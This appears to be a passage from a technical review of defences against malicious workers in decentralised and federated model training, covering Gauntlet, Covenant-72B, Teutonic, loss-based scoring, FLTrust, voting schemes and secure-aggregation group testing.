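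Lidin and colleagues noticed that the ranking within a round was much more reliable than the scores. For example, workers that processed more data tended to rank higher. They therefore use OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. Each round counts as a match between the workers tested, who are ranked by their LossScores on random data. A worker's rating rises when the worker places higher than its current rating would suggest and falls when it places lower. The rating carries over between rounds, like the trust scores in ByGARS and BANT.

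A rating only shows how a worker compares with others, though, not whether it is good enough to include. If all five workers in a match send harmful updates, the least harmful one still wins.

Because testing is limited, an attacker can also go several rounds without being tested. If 25 workers take part and the validator tests five at random, each worker has a 20% chance of being tested in any round. The chance of going ten rounds without a test is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. During that time, a highly rated worker that turns malicious can stay among the top scorers. BANT would exclude a worker as soon as its update raised the loss on the scoring set, but this requires its server to test every update.

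### Did the worker use its own data?

All updates are public because the workers need to download them, so a worker could copy another worker's update and upload it before the window closes. It could also register several accounts and send the same update from each. Both tricks pass the loss test, as the mimic attack does.

To expose them, Gauntlet assigns each worker its own subset of the training data in every round. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on other texts. The validator compares the two and keeps a running average μ for each worker:

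μ ← γμ + (1 − γ)·sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The sign is +1 or −1, and γ determines how long past results count. If a worker's update does better on its assigned data than on other data in 90% of tests, its μ settles around 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a worker copies someone else's update, its own assigned data are no different from any other data for that update, so either sign is equally likely and μ stays around zero.

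With γ = 0.9, for example, chance alone would typically move a copier's μ about 0.23 above or below zero, so it would sometimes be clearly positive. A copier could also train a little on its assigned data and add the result to the copied update. Since only the sign counts, the extra training would only need to outweigh the chance difference between two batches. Lidin and colleagues don't report a test of this strategy or say how often the comparison detected copiers.

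### Fast checks and the final score

The loss test requires running the model, so the validator uses cheaper checks for most workers. It penalises a worker that uploads nothing, misses the time window or sends data in the wrong format. It also checks whether the worker's copy of the model is up to date. For this purpose each worker sends two parameter values from every tensor (a block of parameters), and the validator computes

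SyncScore = (average absolute difference from the validator's values)/α

where α is the learning rate. Because the real step uses signs, it moves each parameter by α, so the SyncScore is a rough count of how many steps the worker's model is away from the validator's. With α = 0.001, an average difference of 0.004 gives a SyncScore of 4, which is above the threshold of 3. The check shows whether a worker has the current model, but not whether its update came from training that model.

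Each time a worker fails any of these checks, the validator multiplies its μ by 0.75. The final score is

PeerScore = μ × rating

A worker with a rating of 25 and a μ of 0.8 has a score of 20. If it fails the checks in three rounds and nothing else changes, its μ drops to 0.8 × 0.75³ = 0.34 and its score to about 8.4. The validator always includes the current top scorers in the fast checks, so a worker whose connection fails quickly loses its place among them.

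When μ is negative, the formula can raise a worker's score for failing a check instead of lowering it. For example, a worker with a rating of 25 and a μ of −0.8 has a score of −20, which rises to −15 after a failed check.

### From scores to money and credit

The validator subtracts the lowest score from everyone's score, raises each result to the power c and divides by the total. Each worker's share of the payment is then

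(score − lowest score)ᶜ / (sum of the same expression over all workers)

Lidin and colleagues set c to 2. For scores of 20, 10 and 0, the squares are 400, 100 and 0, so the workers receive 80%, 20% and nothing. With c = 1, the first two would receive 67% and 33%.

The payment shares are separate from credit. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the 15 top-scoring workers each had a credit of 1/15. The others had no credit but could still earn tokens.

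Several validators score the workers, and each validator must stake tokens that it can lose for dishonest or faulty work. A protocol called Yuma consensus combines the payment shares they assign. But only the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of top scorers and the saved copies of the model for newcomers, so training still depended on one trusted machine.

The exponent is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many accounts, so that someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs) uses all ten to produce one good update. This works only if splitting the hardware lowers the score enough. If all scores are measured from the lowest one, two accounts that each score s earn more than one account that scores S when 2s² is greater than S², that is, when s is above 71% of S. For ten accounts, the threshold is 32%. Ratings come from ranks, so they need not fall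 in proportion to computing power, and splitting might still earn more.

Subtracting the lowest score creates another opportunity. Suppose somebody adds a fourth account to the example and deliberately drives its score down to −20, by sending updates that do worse on its assigned data than on other data. The payments change as follows:

| Score | Share without the fourth account | Share with it |
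|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 55% |
| 10 | 20% | 31% |
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| −20 | – | 0% |

The owner of the second or third account gains from this even though the quality of the account's updates hasn't changed. This calculation follows the published formula, but the program may contain a safeguard that the paper omits. Registration costs could also make the trick unprofitable.

This kind of gaming is a concern across Bittensor. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from the network's subnets and proposed several changes to tie rewards more closely to performance, including splitting new tokens by performance.

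### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds on FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web pages. Each round, the validators scored five workers and the system aggregated 15 updates, so at least ten of those updates had not gone through the loss test in that round.

Workers received a script that processed about 400,000 tokens (pieces of words) per round. They could change the script, and a single H100 GPU had time to process more tokens in each round. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using 15 workers they controlled. The table shows percentage accuracy on three tests of common sense and science knowledge.

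| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW, controlled workers | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The two models are practically equal. In the first half of the run, the Gauntlet model's loss fell faster per round than the AdamW model's, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that payment led workers to process more data or tune their settings. That is plausible, but if workers did process more data, the open network may have used up to 80 billion more tokens to reach the same result. Nobody controlled how much each worker processed, so the run can't show how efficient the training was per token.

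### A simulation without an attacker

The paper's direct evidence about the rating comes from a simulation with three workers. One used the default 400,000 tokens per round and another used 800,000. The third paused for three rounds early on and then continued from its outdated model. LossScores jumped from step to step, but the order of the workers was consistent. The rating soon put the worker with extra data clearly ahead, while the delayed worker fell behind.

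The rating detected a fault in the third worker that the fast checks might have missed. Three missed steps can move a parameter by at most 3α, so this worker's SyncScore would initially have been no higher than the threshold.

However, none of the three workers was trying to deceive the validator. The simulation included no reversed gradients, copied updates or small deviations, and no worker that behaved well until it had earned a high rating. The simulation shows that the rating can separate workers that differ in effort or synchronisation, at least in a group of three. *SENTINEL* (2026) tested deliberate manipulation in a different kind of open training, in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The experiments included manipulation of both those results and the gradients. Validation loss remained stable with *SENTINEL*'s checks and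 got significantly worse without them.

### Weaknesses that the developers acknowledge

Lidin and colleagues name two remaining dangers. The scoring may fail to detect some malicious behavior. A single bad update may also do damage before the validator can lower the sender's score, for example if a trusted worker suddenly sends an enormous vector.

Gauntlet rescales every update to length one because of the second danger. Taking only the sign of the total would not be enough, because an enormous update would still determine that sign in every entry it touches. With 15 updates of equal length, one worker has much less influence. The researchers say that rescaling "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" and did not slow training in a simulation where all workers cooperated. They don't give figures for the reduction or say how they identified the byzantine peers. They chose this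 approach because many of the more sophisticated defences require a lot of extra computation or slow convergence.

Rescaling assumes that the workers' data come from the same distribution, so that honest updates have similar lengths. This is reasonable when Gauntlet assigns random parts of one dataset, but a worker that processes far more data could deserve a larger share than rescaling allows.

The system also depends on the cloud provider that stores the updates, and it works best when all workers hold the same model. In an earlier version, the models of workers and validators could drift apart somewhat, which made it hard to tell whether the update or the drift had caused a poor score.

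These problems are not specific to Gauntlet. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) still lists payment rules that resist manipulation as an open problem. It also states that it is unknown whether robust aggregation rules such as the coordinate-wise median keep their guarantees at the scale of today's language models.

### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, the same group reported a much larger run in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Registration was open, but few people could afford to take part because each worker was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which are expensive data-centre hardware.

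The training method, SparseLoCo, keeps communication low. In each round, a worker trains its copy of the model for 30 steps and computes the net change. It sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and carries the rest over to later rounds. A round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

Gauntlet selected the updates, but unlike in the earlier description, the data assigned to different workers could overlap and the final step did not use signs. To stop any one worker from dominating the average, the system scaled the updates relative to their median length. If the median is 1 and one worker sends an update of length 50, that update no longer counts 50 times as much as a typical one.

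The report gives the following participation figures:

| | Workers |
|---|---|
| Maximum number of updates aggregated per round | 20 |
| Average number submitting updates | 24.4 |
| Average number whose updates were aggregated | 16.9 |
| Different worker IDs over the whole run | at least 70 |

On average, 7.5 workers per round submitted an update that the system didn't use. Some were intentional spares, because Gauntlet's operators wanted replacements ready whenever a worker dropped out. But about three places per round also went unfilled on average, so the checks probably rejected some of the other workers. Lidin and colleagues list failed checks, low quality and suspected copying as reasons, but don't say how many workers fell into each group.

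They call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several IDs, which Gauntlet's designers anticipated when they built a test for duplicates. The true number could be higher or lower than 70.

The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the finished model and three others, all tested without examples in the prompt. INTELLECT-1 was also trained over the internet, but only by approved workers. K2 and LLaMA-2-70B were trained in conventional data centres.

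| Test | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 77.4 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 70.3 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 63.3 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
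| MMLU | 67.1 | 32.7 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with fewer training tokens than either. It leads on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because of a short final training phase on better data, which used about 1.3% of the tokens and raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, which were both trained in data centres, are also old models. In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark writes that Covenant-72B "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026" and finds the way it was trained more remarkable than the model.

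### What the finished model shows about detection

The result shows that an open network can train a competent model of this size, and that any bad updates that got through did not ruin it. It doesn't show that Gauntlet recognised malicious workers, because neither report gives error rates and nobody knows how many attackers there were, or whether there were any.

A run could have gone well even with several undetected attackers. In Zeno's tests, plain averaging still worked when eight of 20 workers sent reversed gradients, and Gauntlet also limits the length of each update.

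Free-riding would be even harder to see in the final model. If 17 workers contributed to a round and five of them copied the updates of five others, the average would still consist entirely of genuine updates, but it would be based on data from 12 workers instead of 17. The model would probably be almost as good, even though the network had paid five workers for copied updates.

Late in the training run, the loss stopped falling, and the team found that multiplying the combined step by 0.65 helped. A shorter step reduces the effect of noise from any source, including ordinary variation between batches and poor updates from workers, so the improvement does not show which source was the cause.

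The published figures don't allow an estimate of recall either. Leaving out 7.5 of 24.4 workers at random would exclude 31% of the malicious ones, so Gauntlet would have to exclude a larger share to beat chance. To test whether it does, the operators could register their own workers, have them copy updates or reverse their gradients, and record how often Gauntlet excludes them and how often it excludes workers known to be honest. A second training run with the same workers but no loss test would show how much the test contributes to the model's quality.

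### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that its founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the network, of keeping control over it. Dare and Steeves had co-written the 2025 Gauntlet paper with others. According to Dare, Steeves had stopped the flow of new tokens to Covenant's subnets, interfered with its communication channels and infrastructure, and sold tokens to pressure the company. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement, which shows another weakness of paying workers in tokens, whose value can fall for reasons unrelated to the workers' updates.

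Steeves denied the accusations the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying he had no power to stop the token emissions. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant's three subnets because they weren't running and were destroying ("burning") nearly all their tokens. If that is right, Gauntlet was paying workers little or nothing by then. He did not respond to the broader claim about who controls the network.

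Gauntlet's tests protect a model from its workers, but not from whoever controls the network that pays those workers. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* states that one foundation operates the machines that approve transactions and that only a small group, the Triumvirate, can upgrade the blockchain. Steeves has published a plan for full decentralisation by about December 2027.

Dare said his team would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere. On Bittensor, a project called Teutonic took over subnet 3 within days and replaced Gauntlet with a new mechanism, according to TAO Daily, a news site that strongly favours the network. Steeves announced at the time that Teutonic would train a model with a trillion parameters. The first published result is a model with 8.6 billion.

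Teutonic compares whole models instead of combining updates. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, workers take the current best model, the "king", train it however they like and submit the entire result as a challenger. The evaluator runs both models on the same passages of text and computes the difference in loss on each. It resamples these differences 10,000 times to estimate a cautious lower limit for the average improvement, and the challenger becomes king only if this limit is above 0.0015. The time-stamped block that records the submission helps determine which passages are used, presumably so that nobody can train on them in advance, much as Zeno draws its samples last.

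Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, the evaluator completed 2,163 duels, and the challenger won 203. The default error probability was 0.001 per duel, so if that estimate is accurate, at most about two of those wins should be due to chance. A duel is a far stricter test than a Gauntlet match, and no untested update can reach the model. However, the work in the other 1,960 submissions was discarded, whereas Gauntlet combines contributions from many workers in every step. The winner of a duel also gets all the credit instead of a fifteenth or a twentieth, so if its model has a flaw that doesn't show up in the loss, no other worker's contribution dilutes it.

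dendriteholdings report an average of 62.3% for the model on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced these scores, and the published description doesn't say whether the training data contained the test questions. It names the 191st king as the best, although 12 later challengers won their duels. Lower loss on the evaluator's passages and a better model were apparently not quite the same thing.

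## Where loss-based scores stop separating workers

A loss-based score can rank workers wrongly because it is too noisy or because it measures the wrong thing. A larger scoring set reduces the noise, but it doesn't help when an attacker changes model behaviour that the set doesn't cover, or when an honest worker's data differ from the set. In many federated systems the server can't compute the scores because it has no suitable data or can't see individual updates.

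### How often noise reverses a ranking

Suppose the server tests an honest and a malicious update on the same n samples. For each sample, it subtracts the loss after the honest update from the loss after the malicious one. Let Δ be the average of this difference over the whole data distribution and σ its standard deviation from sample to sample. The gap that the server measures is the average of n such differences. It has mean Δ and standard deviation σ/√n, and it roughly follows a bell curve. The malicious update outranks the honest one when the measured gap is negative, which happens with probability

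Φ(−Δ√n/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For example, if Δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, a malicious update gets a better score than an honest one 42% of the time with four samples, the number used in Zeno's main experiments. The server then does little better than chance. The error rate falls to 16% with 100 samples and 0.1% with 900. If eight of 20 workers are malicious, there are 96 pairs of one malicious and one honest worker, and on average the server ranks about 40 of them wrongly with four samples and 15 with 100. If Δ is half as large, the server needs four times as many samples for the same error rate.

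The server should compare two workers on the same samples. Some samples are hard for any version of the model, and subtracting one worker's loss from the other's removes most of that shared variation. Scores from different rounds don't have this advantage, which fits what Gauntlet's developers observed: rankings within a round were steadier than the scores themselves.

The formula treats the two updates as fixed, but an honest worker's update depends on the batch it drew, so the true gap varies from round to round. If the gap's standard deviation across rounds is 0.02, the chance of a wrong ranking with 100 samples rises from 16% to 24%, and even a much larger scoring set cannot bring it below 16%.

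The best remedy is to average scores over many rounds, as ByGARS++ does. If each worker stays honest or malicious throughout, averaging reduces both the sampling noise and the noise from the workers' batches. This may be how GAAvernor coped with overlapping rewards on MNIST.

But a trust score only helps if the same workers take part repeatedly. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, point out that defences that rely on workers' past behaviour don't suit federated learning on phones, where the server picks a few devices per round from a huge population. One of their experiments had 342,477 users, with 50 taking part in each of 1,500 rounds. That makes 75,000 places, so more than three quarters of the users never took part, and few of the others can have done so often enough for an average score to be informative.

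### Why ranking gets harder as training succeeds

Reversed gradients show how the gap changes during training. Let g be the true gradient and γ the step size. For a short step, an honest worker that sends g lowers the loss by about γ‖g‖², and a malicious one that sends −g raises it by the same amount, so Δ = 2γ‖g‖². On a single sample, the difference between the two is 2γ times the inner product of g with that sample's own gradient. Its standard deviation is 2γ‖g‖s, where s measures how much the samples' gradients vary along the direction of g. Dividing one by the other gives

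Δ/σ = ‖g‖/s

The step size cancels out, so a longer trial step doesn't help as long as the approximation holds. Near a minimum, ‖g‖ approaches zero, but the spread s usually doesn't, because the gradients of individual samples still point in different directions. In the example with 100 samples, halving the gradient raises the error rate from 16% to 31%. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth, the server needs a hundred times as many samples to rank workers as accurately as before.

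In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar effect for random noise. They believe the noise becomes harder to spot late in training because honest updates then look more like noise too. The trust scores in ByGARS++ also fell back towards zero for all workers as the model converged.

Training can still converge with a poor ranking. Suppose there are only two workers, one sending g and the other −g, and the server keeps the update with the higher score. If it picks the wrong one with probability p, the average step is

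(1 − p)·g − p·g = (1 − 2p)·g

If the server trusts the attacker in 42% of rounds (p = 42%), the average update is 0.16g, so on average the model still moves in the right direction, at about a sixth of the normal speed. Mistakes also do less damage towards the end of training, when g is small, because applying −g raises the loss by only about γ‖g‖². A convergence proof can rely on both facts without establishing who sent the updates. Zeno's theorem also allows a remaining error that never shrinks, so once training has reached that level, the theorem requires nothing further of the ranking.

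Attackers can also keep the gap small on purpose by sending small deviations.

### Targeted attacks

A loss-based score depends only on the model's predictions for the scoring data, so two updates that lead to the same predictions there get the same score, whatever the model does with other inputs. A backdoor affects inputs with a particular mark, and an ordinary scoring set doesn't contain such inputs. Δ can then be close to zero, which makes the chance of a wrong ranking about 50% for any number of samples. If the malicious update happens to lower the ordinary loss more than the honest one does, Δ is negative, and a larger scoring set makes a wrong ranking more likely. With Δ = −0.02 and σ = 0.2, the malicious update gets the better score 84% of the time with 100 samples and 99.9% of the time with 900.

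None of the 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues tested uses the loss-decrease score, but FLTrust is similar. Its server trains on its own small, clean dataset and compares the resulting update with each worker's. A worker's credit is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server also rescales every worker's update to the length of its own update. Zeno++ also tests the angle between an update and a gradient from the server's data, so weaknesses of FLTrust are likely to affect loss-based scores too.

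The next table shows results on MNIST, averaged over two common training algorithms. DnC removes updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most. FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise. The success rate of a targeted attack is the share of manipulated test inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended.

| Rule | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, even data | Accuracy, untargeted attacks, uneven data | Success of targeted attacks, even data | Success of targeted attacks, uneven data |
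|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 73.2% | 51.8% | 84.3% | 69.1% |
| Krum | 71.2% | 45.7% | 15.9% | 42.4% |
| Median | 88.9% | 56.0% | 40.3% | 44.5% |
| DnC | 96.4% | 70.3% | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| FLAME | 90.2% | 63.0% | 9.1% | 35.3% |
| FLTrust | 94.4% | 89.6% | 20.6% | 17.1% |

Targeted attacks succeeded an average of 18.8% of the time against FLTrust across all settings, the lowest rate of any defence. Its lead comes from the settings where workers' data differed. When all workers had similar data, more of these attacks were stopped by FLAME and Krum, neither of which needs data on the server.

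Under the targeted attacks, models trained with FLTrust reached an average accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 89.6% for plain averaging. The attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time with plain averaging, and the rate was 58 points lower with FLTrust, a difference that accuracy alone would hardly have revealed. In Palit's experiments, a backdoor succeeded almost as often when the server used a scoring set as when it didn't.

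Success rates like these depend a lot on the set-up. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports that Krum and Bulyan fail to reduce the success of targeted attacks even when data is evenly distributed across workers, while Zhang and colleagues rank both among the better defences against such attacks.

If the server's operator knows which behaviour to look for, they can add examples of it to the scoring set, but this doesn't help against an unknown mark. Combining the server's data with a comparison between workers seems more promising, since FLAME did best with evenly distributed data and FLTrust with unevenly distributed data. Zhang and colleagues tested each defence on its own, so their results don't show how well a combination would work.

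### Honest workers with rare data

Suppose that a tenth of the scoring samples are pictures of the digit 0, and that one honest worker holds nothing but zeros. Its update lowers the loss on zeros by 0.5 and raises the loss on the other digits by 0.1, because it pushes the model towards seeing zeros everywhere. Its score is

0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.04

A worker that sends a zero vector scores 0 and ranks above the first worker, although the model may never learn to recognize zeros without the first worker. If zeros made up 20% of the scoring set, the first worker's update would score +0.02. So the sign of the score depends on the mix of samples in the scoring set, and drawing more samples from the same mix won't change the sign.

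Rules that compare updates with one another also struggle when workers hold different data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains that workers with only some of the classes send gradients that point in "legitimately different directions". Krum may then switch between groups of honest workers, or treat an attack in the middle as the consensus.

Every defence in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues was less effective against untargeted attacks when the data were uneven. On MNIST, FLTrust lost about five points of accuracy, while DnC and FLAME lost 26 and 27. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust for uneven data. FLTrust's result depends on the server's data having the same distribution as the workers'. *XFED* (2026) reports that FLTrust becomes less accurate and more vulnerable when the server's data are skewed towards one class.

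With plain averaging, targeted attacks succeeded less often on uneven data. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, warns against taking such a result as evidence that uneven data generally protect against backdoors.

### Letting other workers vote

Accuracy doesn't show which honest workers a defence excludes. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Preventing harm to the rare in combating the malicious*. They trained image classifiers with ten workers, of which seven had ordinary data and two were malicious. The tenth was honest and was the only worker with training pictures of one class, either the digit 0 in MNIST or aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.

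Their method gives outliers a second chance:

1. The server adds up each model's squared distances to all the others and averages the five models with the lowest totals, much like multi-Krum, the version of Krum that keeps several updates.
2. It sends the five remaining models to all workers, who test them on their own test data. A worker votes for a model if it is at least as accurate as the current shared model.
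3. The server readmits any model that gets more than half of the votes.
4. A deep Q-network chooses how much weight to give each readmitted model. It knows the round, how far the voting lags behind training, the model's accuracy and its share of the votes. Its reward is the gain in accuracy from mixing the readmitted model into the shared one.

Voting begins in round 100 of 500 and runs in parallel with training, so the server doesn't have to wait for it.

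The table shows how often each method used the rare-data worker's model, followed by how often it used a malicious worker's model, on MNIST. The last two attacks create false models that stay close to honest ones or exploit the server's rule.

| Attack | Multi-Krum | FLAME | Voting, fixed weight | Voting, pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 74.5% / 0% | 98.9% / 0% |
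| Small deviations | 0% / 21.5% | 0% / 18.5% | 71.0% / 10.3% | 76.0% / 8.5% |
| Min-Max | 0% / 17.0% | 0% / 29.3% | 57.2% / 13.6% | 73.5% / 10.3% |
| Fang | 0% / 34.7% | 0% / 30.1% | 49.0% / 17.4% | 64.0% / 14.6% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME never used the honest worker with rare data, but under the last attack they used a malicious worker's model about a third of the time. Multi-Krum dropped five of the ten models in every round. Under the Fang attack, 1.3 of those five were malicious on average, a precision of 26%, compared with 20% for random choice. Voting with the pre-trained network dropped about 2.9 models per round, of which 1.7 were malicious, a precision of about 58%.

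On the full MNIST test set, the voting method beat multi-Krum by about seven points of accuracy under flipped labels. The gap is modest for such a serious failure, but even a model that never recognises a zero loses only about ten points, because nine tenths of the pictures show other digits.

Most of the separation between rare data and malicious data came from the votes. With flipped labels, voting with a fixed weight of 1/6 already readmitted the rare-data worker's model about three quarters of the time and never readmitted a malicious one. The shared model still couldn't recognise the rare class, because the readmitted model had too little weight. When the Q-network gave it more weight, the rare-data worker's model also passed the vote more often, perhaps because the shared model had changed. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly improved how the server used an honest worker's update,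 and only indirectly improved how well it identified that worker.

Jiang and colleagues added pictures from a small outside dataset with all ten classes to every worker's test data, so the voters could see that the rare-data model recognised zeros. Without these pictures, which a real system might not have, most voters would have had little reason to accept the model. The method therefore needs representative labelled data, as Zeno does, but keeps it with the workers instead of the server. It also needs an honest majority.

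Jiang and colleagues describe DiverseFL, which judges each worker by its own kind of data. The server computes a reference gradient from a small sample of a worker's data and compares that worker's update with it, so having rare data does not harm the worker's score. But according to Jiang and colleagues, DiverseFL assumes that workers are faulty rather than deliberately dishonest, which leaves it vulnerable to poisoned data and backdoors. AutoBANT, which tests mixtures of updates, does not make that assumption.

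### Detection that did not carry over to new data

Khan and colleagues re-tested FLDetector, which gives each worker a suspicion score without using the loss. The server predicts each worker's next update from that worker's earlier updates and measures how far the real update is from the prediction. It averages this distance over several rounds to get the score, splits the workers into groups and removes the group with the higher scores.

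A fifth of the workers were malicious, and Khan and colleagues made small changes to the pictures or labels to make the task harder. FLDetector found every malicious worker and flagged no honest one on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but it found no malicious workers on FEMNIST. FEMNIST contains characters written by thousands of people, and each worker has one person's handwriting. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates are farther apart on such data, so a malicious update no longer stands out. This isn't direct evidence about loss-based scores, but it shows that perfect detection on one dataset is weak evidence of how well a method will work on another. FedLAW's detection rates did not fall consistently as the data became more uneven, but the method was given the number of honest workers.

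The tests used for most defences are too easy to reveal such failures. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about half used evenly distributed data, around 30% relied on MNIST and about 40% tested only simple attacks. Just 4% measured how well the model worked for individual workers. GAAvernor's detection experiment combined MNIST, evenly distributed data and a simple attack.

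Newer loss-based rules aren't always compared with stronger defences. *FedGreed* (2025) compares its rule with averaging, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and multi-Krum on uneven data, with three, five or eight malicious workers out of ten. As in GAAvernor's tests, none of these competing rules can be expected to withstand attacks by half the workers or more, so a comparison with Zeno or BANT would be more informative. In an independent benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and attack success but not how many honest and malicious workers each defence excluded.

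### Finding data for the server

For their own tests, Khan and colleagues chose defences that need no server data, because a real server may not have any. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Fed-Credit* and add that privacy rules can make it hard to collect a representative set. Their method compares each worker's model with the shared model and turns the similarity into a credibility score that also depends on earlier rounds. But it again assumes that fewer than half of the workers are malicious. After each round the server also subtracts the lowest score from every score, so at least one worker always ends up with a credibility of zero, even if all of them are honest. With uneven data, that could easily be the worker with the most unusual records.

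Sometimes the server has data anyway. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider first trains a model on its own clean pictures and then lets workers fine-tune it. The provider can keep 100 pictures per class, 1,000 in all, and use them to run FLTrust with little extra effort. This works well for classes the provider already knows, but it doesn't help judge a worker that contributes something new.

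A server can also generate the data it needs. *FedIDM* (2026) judges updates with condensed data, a small artificial set that stands in for real examples. Without the step that makes the condensed data trustworthy, polluted examples caused the method to misjudge updates. Even with that step, the model got worse as the workers' data became more uneven.

### Scoring workers under secure aggregation

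Secure aggregation is a different obstacle because it hides the individual updates that the server would have to test. In a common version, workers add random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three workers have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and −4, and their masks are 7, −12 and 5. The server receives 7.9, −11 and 1, which add up to −2.1, the same as the original updates. The server can test that sum and find that applying it raises the loss, but it can't tell which worker is responsible. The −11 looks the most suspicious, although it comes from an honest worker.

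*FedGT* (2023) tests overlapping groups of workers instead of individuals. It uses secure aggregation within each group, so the server sees only one combined model per group. The server tests each model and infers from the pattern of results which workers are malicious. It then leaves out the suspects and combines the remaining updates, again with secure aggregation.

Three groups can be enough for seven workers if only one is malicious:

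| Group | Workers |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 |

Every worker belongs to a different combination of groups. If groups A and C fail the test and B passes, worker 5 must be the malicious one, because it is the only worker in both A and C but not in B. SHARE, the earlier scheme with separate clusters, couldn't trace a bad result to one worker this way.

The same groups can lead to the wrong result when two workers are malicious. If workers 1 and 4 are malicious, A and C fail and B passes, as before. A server designed to find one attacker would exclude worker 5, which is honest, and keep both attackers.

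*MUD-PQFed* (2022) also uses overlapping groups, and flags a worker only if every one of its groups looks suspicious. In the example, this rule would flag workers 1, 4 and 5, catching both attackers but also excluding one honest worker. More groups would make it easier to tell honest workers from attackers, but would require more communication and reveal more partial sums to the server.

Grouping also weakens the test. If one of four workers reverses its gradient and the others send g, the group's average is 0.5g. This still lowers the loss, so the server has to detect that the loss fell less than it should have. For short steps, a group of four cuts the effect of one bad update to a quarter but only halves the natural variation between honest workers, so the malicious worker is half as easy to distinguish from that variation as it would be alone. Larger groups protect privacy better but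 make this problem worse.

*MUD-PQFed* adds checks for cheating within the protocol. Workers must commit to their values so that they can't send different updates to different groups. However, the test of the updates only checks whether a group's total is within a reasonable range, so small deviations could pass.

In Jiang and colleagues' voting method, voters currently see the rejected models in full. A voter needs only a model's accuracy, not its parameters, so workers could in principle compute the votes on encrypted models, which Jiang and colleagues propose as future work. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* suggests avoiding the problem by having each device prove which software it ran. Such a proof doesn't penalise a worker for having rare data, but every worker needs a device that the server can trust to produce it.
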